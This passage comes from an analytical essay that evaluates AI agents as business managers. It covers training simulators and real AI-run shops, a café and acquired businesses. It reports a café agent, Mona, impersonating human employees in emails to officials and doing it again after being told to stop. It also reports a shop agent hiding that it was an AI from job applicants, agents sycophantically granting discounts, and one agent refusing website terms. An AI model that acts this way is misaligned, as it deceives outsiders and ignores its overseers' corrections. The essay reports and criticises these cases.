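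The difficulty is worse for a university. The designer of a simulated University of Nebraska–Lincoln would have to decide how many research grants the university would lose by closing its statistics department, which is what the administration and the faculty disagreed about. A model trained in the simulation would learn the designer's opinion as if it were fact.

Training in a simulator can also reinforce behaviour that works only there. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. A model trained to raise its bank balance there could learn to make such promises. If nobody in the simulation discovers lies or investigates price-fixing, reinforcement learning will make both more likely. Designers who anticipate these problems can add auditors, regulators and suppliers that remember past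 dealings.

### Carrying the skill elsewhere

Varying a simulator's settings at random, a technique used in robotics, can partly make up for its errors. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a model in simulation to turn a block in a robot's fingers. Because the simulation was inaccurate, the researchers varied friction, weights and other properties at random between episodes. A model that could cope with all of these variations could also control a real robot hand. A developer could likewise vary how price-sensitive NovaMind's customers are, how fast rivals copy and how long research takes. The model would then have to work out what kind of market it was in, as a new chief executive does.

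This works when real conditions fall within the range of the variations. Engineers know that friction matters and are unsure only how much there is. In business, plans often fail because of a factor that nobody included in the simulation at all.

There is some direct evidence that practice in a simulated workplace carries over to other tests. In 2026 the data company Surge AI trained an open model, GLM 4.6, in Corecraft, a simulation of a company's customer-support department. After a short period of training, the model's success rate on new tasks in the same simulation rose from about 25 to 37 per cent, and its scores on three tests built by other people rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 points. But those tests were also artificial. They measured how well a model uses software tools to complete set tasks, and they included nothing like deciding which market to enter.

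Andon Labs' history suggests that designers improve their simulators mainly by finding out what they left out. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company's agents, which ran small real businesses, handle minor tasks well but "struggle with long-term planning and general judgment". They also regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One agent sold credit towards future purchases on terms that amounted to a very expensive loan. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulator of that name draws on lessons from these businesses and adds suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds. Models can now practise handling these problems, but the company had to run real businesses before it knew to add them.

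Andon Labs also runs a benchmark with real customers, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and try to make money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose predecessor leads *Vending-Bench 2*, came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

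Seventy-seven hours is too short a time to judge a business. By day 30, Fable 5's best simulated company had lost a larger share of its money than Astra's real ones, but it went on to make $12.6 million. A model can also rank well by doing very little, because a business that spends nothing doesn't lose money. The kind of obstacle the models met may be a more useful finding. Faisal reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. NovaMind and the simulated vending machine did not include terms of service, so a model could have practised in both for years without having to decide whether to accept them.

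## AI models in charge of real businesses

Models have also run a few real businesses for months instead of hours. An early, well-documented example is a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. It began as a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payments.

### Anthropic's vending machines

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop for about a month. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic. It could search the web, take notes and change prices at the checkout. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so its orders never went to a real supplier.

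The shop lost money, mostly through obvious mistakes, some of which customers pointed out. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer mentioned this. An employee asked why it gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic staff, who were almost all of its customers. Claudius announced that it would stop, but was offering discounts again within days.

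Feedback on these mistakes came quickly, so the long feedback delays described in the data claim can't explain them. Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had made Claudius too accommodating, and that Claudius lacked the right tools.

Anthropic changed several things at once for the second phase, according to the December instalment of its *Project Vend* (2025). It switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a browser for checking prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. People still approved purchases, stacked the shelves and stepped in when Claudius got into trouble with customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

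Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. One of its messages reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall by $64. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they had many of the same weaknesses.

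One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. This is some evidence against the tacit-judgement claim, since anyone can write down a rule like that. But the models and tools had also changed, and Anthropic's staff had grown tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the rule.

The improved shop was still easy to fool. Claudius and Cash were about to agree a fixed price for onions months in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters talked a separate machine they were testing into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

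*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could run the office vending machine much better than the AI did, though he gave no figures for a machine run by a person. About 25 journalists at Fortune had recently tested Vendo, another of the company's agents, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to act on a forged letter from the hotel, but it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before. A chief executive has many tasks to handle in a week, and Petersson said that such an agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

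### The shop on Union Street

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026). The agent designed the brand, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Two full-time clerks handled the physical work. Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay.

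The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name 13 days later, lists decisions the agent had made that week without approval, such as ordering greeting cards and changing staff schedules. When a checkout tool broke, Luna went to people it calls "the Board". KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

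After about four months, an AI-managed shop in San Francisco had sold about 800 items for a total of $25,000, while running the model had cost about $26,000, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Sales therefore did not cover the cost of the model, even before stock, wages and rent. Just under $62,000 of the original money was left.

Some of Luna's choices made it harder for customers to buy things. Its original plan was to have no price tags and make customers phone it for prices, but the clerks labelled the goods anyway. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although the price on the publisher's label underneath was $25. When a reporter from SFGate visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, the shop had no other customers. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a can of soda, so he had to order it by phone from Luna, which told him that it didn't sell lollipops.

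Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff need time off. Local artists and traders now sell ceramics, tea and children's books in the shop, on terms they negotiate with Luna.

In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

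### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. It hires staff and orders supplies, while human baristas make the coffee and serve customers.

Mona handled much of the set-up well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened wholesaler accounts and got a permit for outdoor seating, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The café later passed a check by Sweden's labour inspectors.

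Mona's daily ordering was much worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilos of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put these and other purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. On some days Mona did not order bread in time, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

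The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 of its budget remained, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs, so the early loss alone was not alarming. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

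The early sales averaged about $400 a day, or $5 to $8 a customer. At that rate, ten purchases bring in at most $80, which probably wouldn't pay one barista for a day. A café with under $5,000 in May could not have survived until November on such sales, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money or paid some of the bills itself.

### Skyfall's three acquisitions

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, bought existing businesses instead of opening new ones. One advantage is that each business has results from before the AI took over. The company uses a network of agents called Steve to run three small online businesses, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

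At one business, monthly revenue has risen by 127.7 per cent. At another, it is still 3 per cent below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. Skyfall announced in July that it wanted to buy a business and double its revenue within six months, so the agents have probably been in charge for less than four months.

The 127.7 per cent growth was in revenue, which a business can raise while losing money, as the agents in CoffeeBench did. The percentage also doesn't show the size of the business. It would be the same for growth from $1,000 to $2,277 a month as for growth from $100,000 to $227,700. A new human owner with fresh money and attention might have achieved similar growth, especially if the previous owner had neglected the business.

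Skyfall's agents also failed to take responsibility for a shared task, a familiar problem in large organisations. During a routine website update, a growth agent assigned the job to an engineering agent, which sent it back, and the two kept passing it to each other. One of them lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules and now has a coordinating agent to settle such disputes.

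### Four kinds of error

The errors in these businesses fall roughly into four kinds, which developers would have to tackle in different ways.

| Kind of error | Examples | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing local knowledge | Eggs for a café without a stove | Ask the staff before ordering |
| Poor memory | Mona's repeated orders, Vendo's forgotten ones | Keep orders in a database and check it each time |
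| Weak strategy | Coke Zero at $3 beside free Coke Zero, a shop with few things people want | Unclear |
| Misconduct | Emails in a colleague's name | Checks that the agent can't skip |

The missing stove is an example of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Nobody had told Mona that the kitchen had no stove, probably because everyone who had stood there could see that. Mona could have found out by asking one question. It had the same problem when it applied for outdoor seating. The application included Mona's own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. A manager new to the building would have lacked the same facts, but would probably have known to go and look.

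Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says Mona over-orders because its context is limited, and it forgets an old order once that order drops out. Ordinary stock-control software would fix much of this. Luna's failure to apply its attendance policy is harder to fix. The policy was in its memory all along, and Luna found it as soon as Andon Labs told it to look, so a bigger memory would not have helped. Luna needed to recognise, after the fifth or tenth late arrival, that its own rule applied.

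Eagerness to please may explain both that episode and Claudius's discounts. In both cases the agent kept making concessions to someone it was dealing with, at the business's expense. If so, the problem would be a fault in training rather than a lack of management experience, and developers could correct it without running thousands of shops.

Poor strategy is the hardest problem to fix. Mona had months of daily evidence that customers had stopped coming to the café. It may have tried sensible remedies that failed, since even a good manager can fail with a bad location or a poor product. But Andon Labs put Luna's shop on a San Francisco street with plenty of foot traffic, and Luna stocked it with board games, candles and books about the dangers of AI. Working out what the neighbourhood would buy is close to what people mean by business judgement, and better notes or a checklist wouldn't supply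 it.

Misconduct was a problem even in businesses this small. Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Luna chose not to tell job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Both agents were dishonest because honesty would have made their task harder, so these cases are more like the sham trades in CoffeeBench than the order for eggs.

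### What a human novice would have done

A novice with $100,000 and a shop on Union Street might well have lost money too, since new shops often do in their first months and gifts are a difficult trade. But the novice would have had some advantages over Luna, such as being able to stand in the shop and see customers pick things up and put them back. Someone there would also soon realise that customers like to see prices on the items.

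A rough calculation shows how much of the loss came from the set-up rather than from Luna's decisions. Suppose the novice had made the same $25,000 of sales in four months, spent half of it on stock, and employed full-time clerks at $20 an hour. Suppose also that the novice took no salary and could replace one clerk by working at the counter.

| Four months, before rent | Luna and two clerks | Novice and two clerks | Novice and one clerk |
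|---|---|---|---|
| Sales minus stock | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Cost of running the model | $26,000 | – | – |
| Clerks' wages | $27,700 | $27,700 | $13,900 |
| Result | −$41,200 | −$15,200 | −$1,400 |

On these assumptions, a novice who made equally poor choices would have lost about $40,000 less, because a novice costs less and can do physical work. Over a full year, Luna would cost $78,000, which is within the range of a human shop manager's salary in San Francisco. Models are getting cheaper quickly, so this disadvantage may not last. But even with a free manager, the shop would not have earned enough to pay two clerks, let alone the rent.

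The table also gives reason to doubt the published accounts. The shop's cash fell by about $38,000, to $62,000, which is less than Luna's estimated loss even before counting rent, furniture and the mural. Unless the clerks worked much less than full time, Andon Labs probably pays some of the shop's costs out of other funds. The true loss would then be larger than the fall in cash.

On the other hand, reporters would not have visited the novice's shop. Some customers come because they are curious about the AI, according to the post published under Luna's name. An ordinary gift shop with the same stock might have sold less than $25,000.

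Nobody ran that comparison, but Skyfall ran one in a simulator called Mini Amusement Parks, a game about running a theme park that it published in late 2025. It found that human players did several times better than the leading AI agents. Newer models may have closed some of the gap since then.

### Few businesses and a lot of help

These cases show that a model can hire staff, get permits and keep a business open, and they show which mistakes models can make. They are poor evidence of how often a model would succeed. Suppose 80 per cent of shops survive their first year under human managers and 60 per cent do under AI managers. By the formula used earlier for comparing outcomes, a researcher would need about 84 shops in each group to detect the difference reliably. Andon Labs has one shop and one café, and no matching human-run businesses to compare them with.

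The models are also out of date. Sonnet 3.7 was already old when Anthropic wrote about the second phase of its shop. Luna's model, Sonnet 4.6, did badly in *CEO-BENCH*, while the later Sonnet 5.5 came first in CoffeeBench. A shop run by one of today's best models might do much better, but it could also meet new problems, as Astra did with websites' terms of service.

All three companies have something to sell. Anthropic sells the Claude models. Skyfall released its results when it launched Steve-001. Andon Labs now has a waiting list for a research preview of Pion, an agent that it says can run any company. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market has no clear purpose except marketing. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders say they don't want to build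 a chain of AI-run shops and are doing this because they think such a future is coming anyway.

Publicity could bias the evidence in either direction. A company has a reason to advertise a 127.7 per cent rise and say less about a flat month. But a café with no stove that orders eggs gets far more attention than one that orders the right amount of milk, so news reports probably make the agents look less competent than they are. Andon Labs deserves some credit for displaying the shop's sales on screens inside and publishing its figures and instructions online.

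Human help is the hardest thing to measure. The clerks at Andon Market overrode Luna and put up price tags, and Carson sometimes ignores its instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Each correction improves the shop's results, which are credited to Luna. Andon Labs' Y Combinator page describes the company's work as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", but people prompted, checked and carried out the dismissal in August. A fair account would record each time someone stepped in and what would probably have happened otherwise.

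People outside the business also do unpaid work. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes. Willison objects that neither the suppliers nor the police who had to deal with Mona's sketch had agreed to take part. He argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. The café's accounts don't include the time these outsiders spend, although a supplier who tires of the emails may start to charge more.

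None of these organisations resembles a university. Each has a single owner, a handful of staff and the goal of making money, so none of the agents has had to choose between groups that want different things. Running a vending machine tests an agent's buying and pricing, but not its ability to decide whether a state should keep a statistics department.

Petersson suggests a cheaper test that would also suit larger organisations. He advises companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves and let an AI run it alongside the real one, to see where the AI fails. A university could do this with its next budget without giving the model any power. The regents could compare the model's proposals with the chancellor's while both were still current, though they would see results only for the option they chose.
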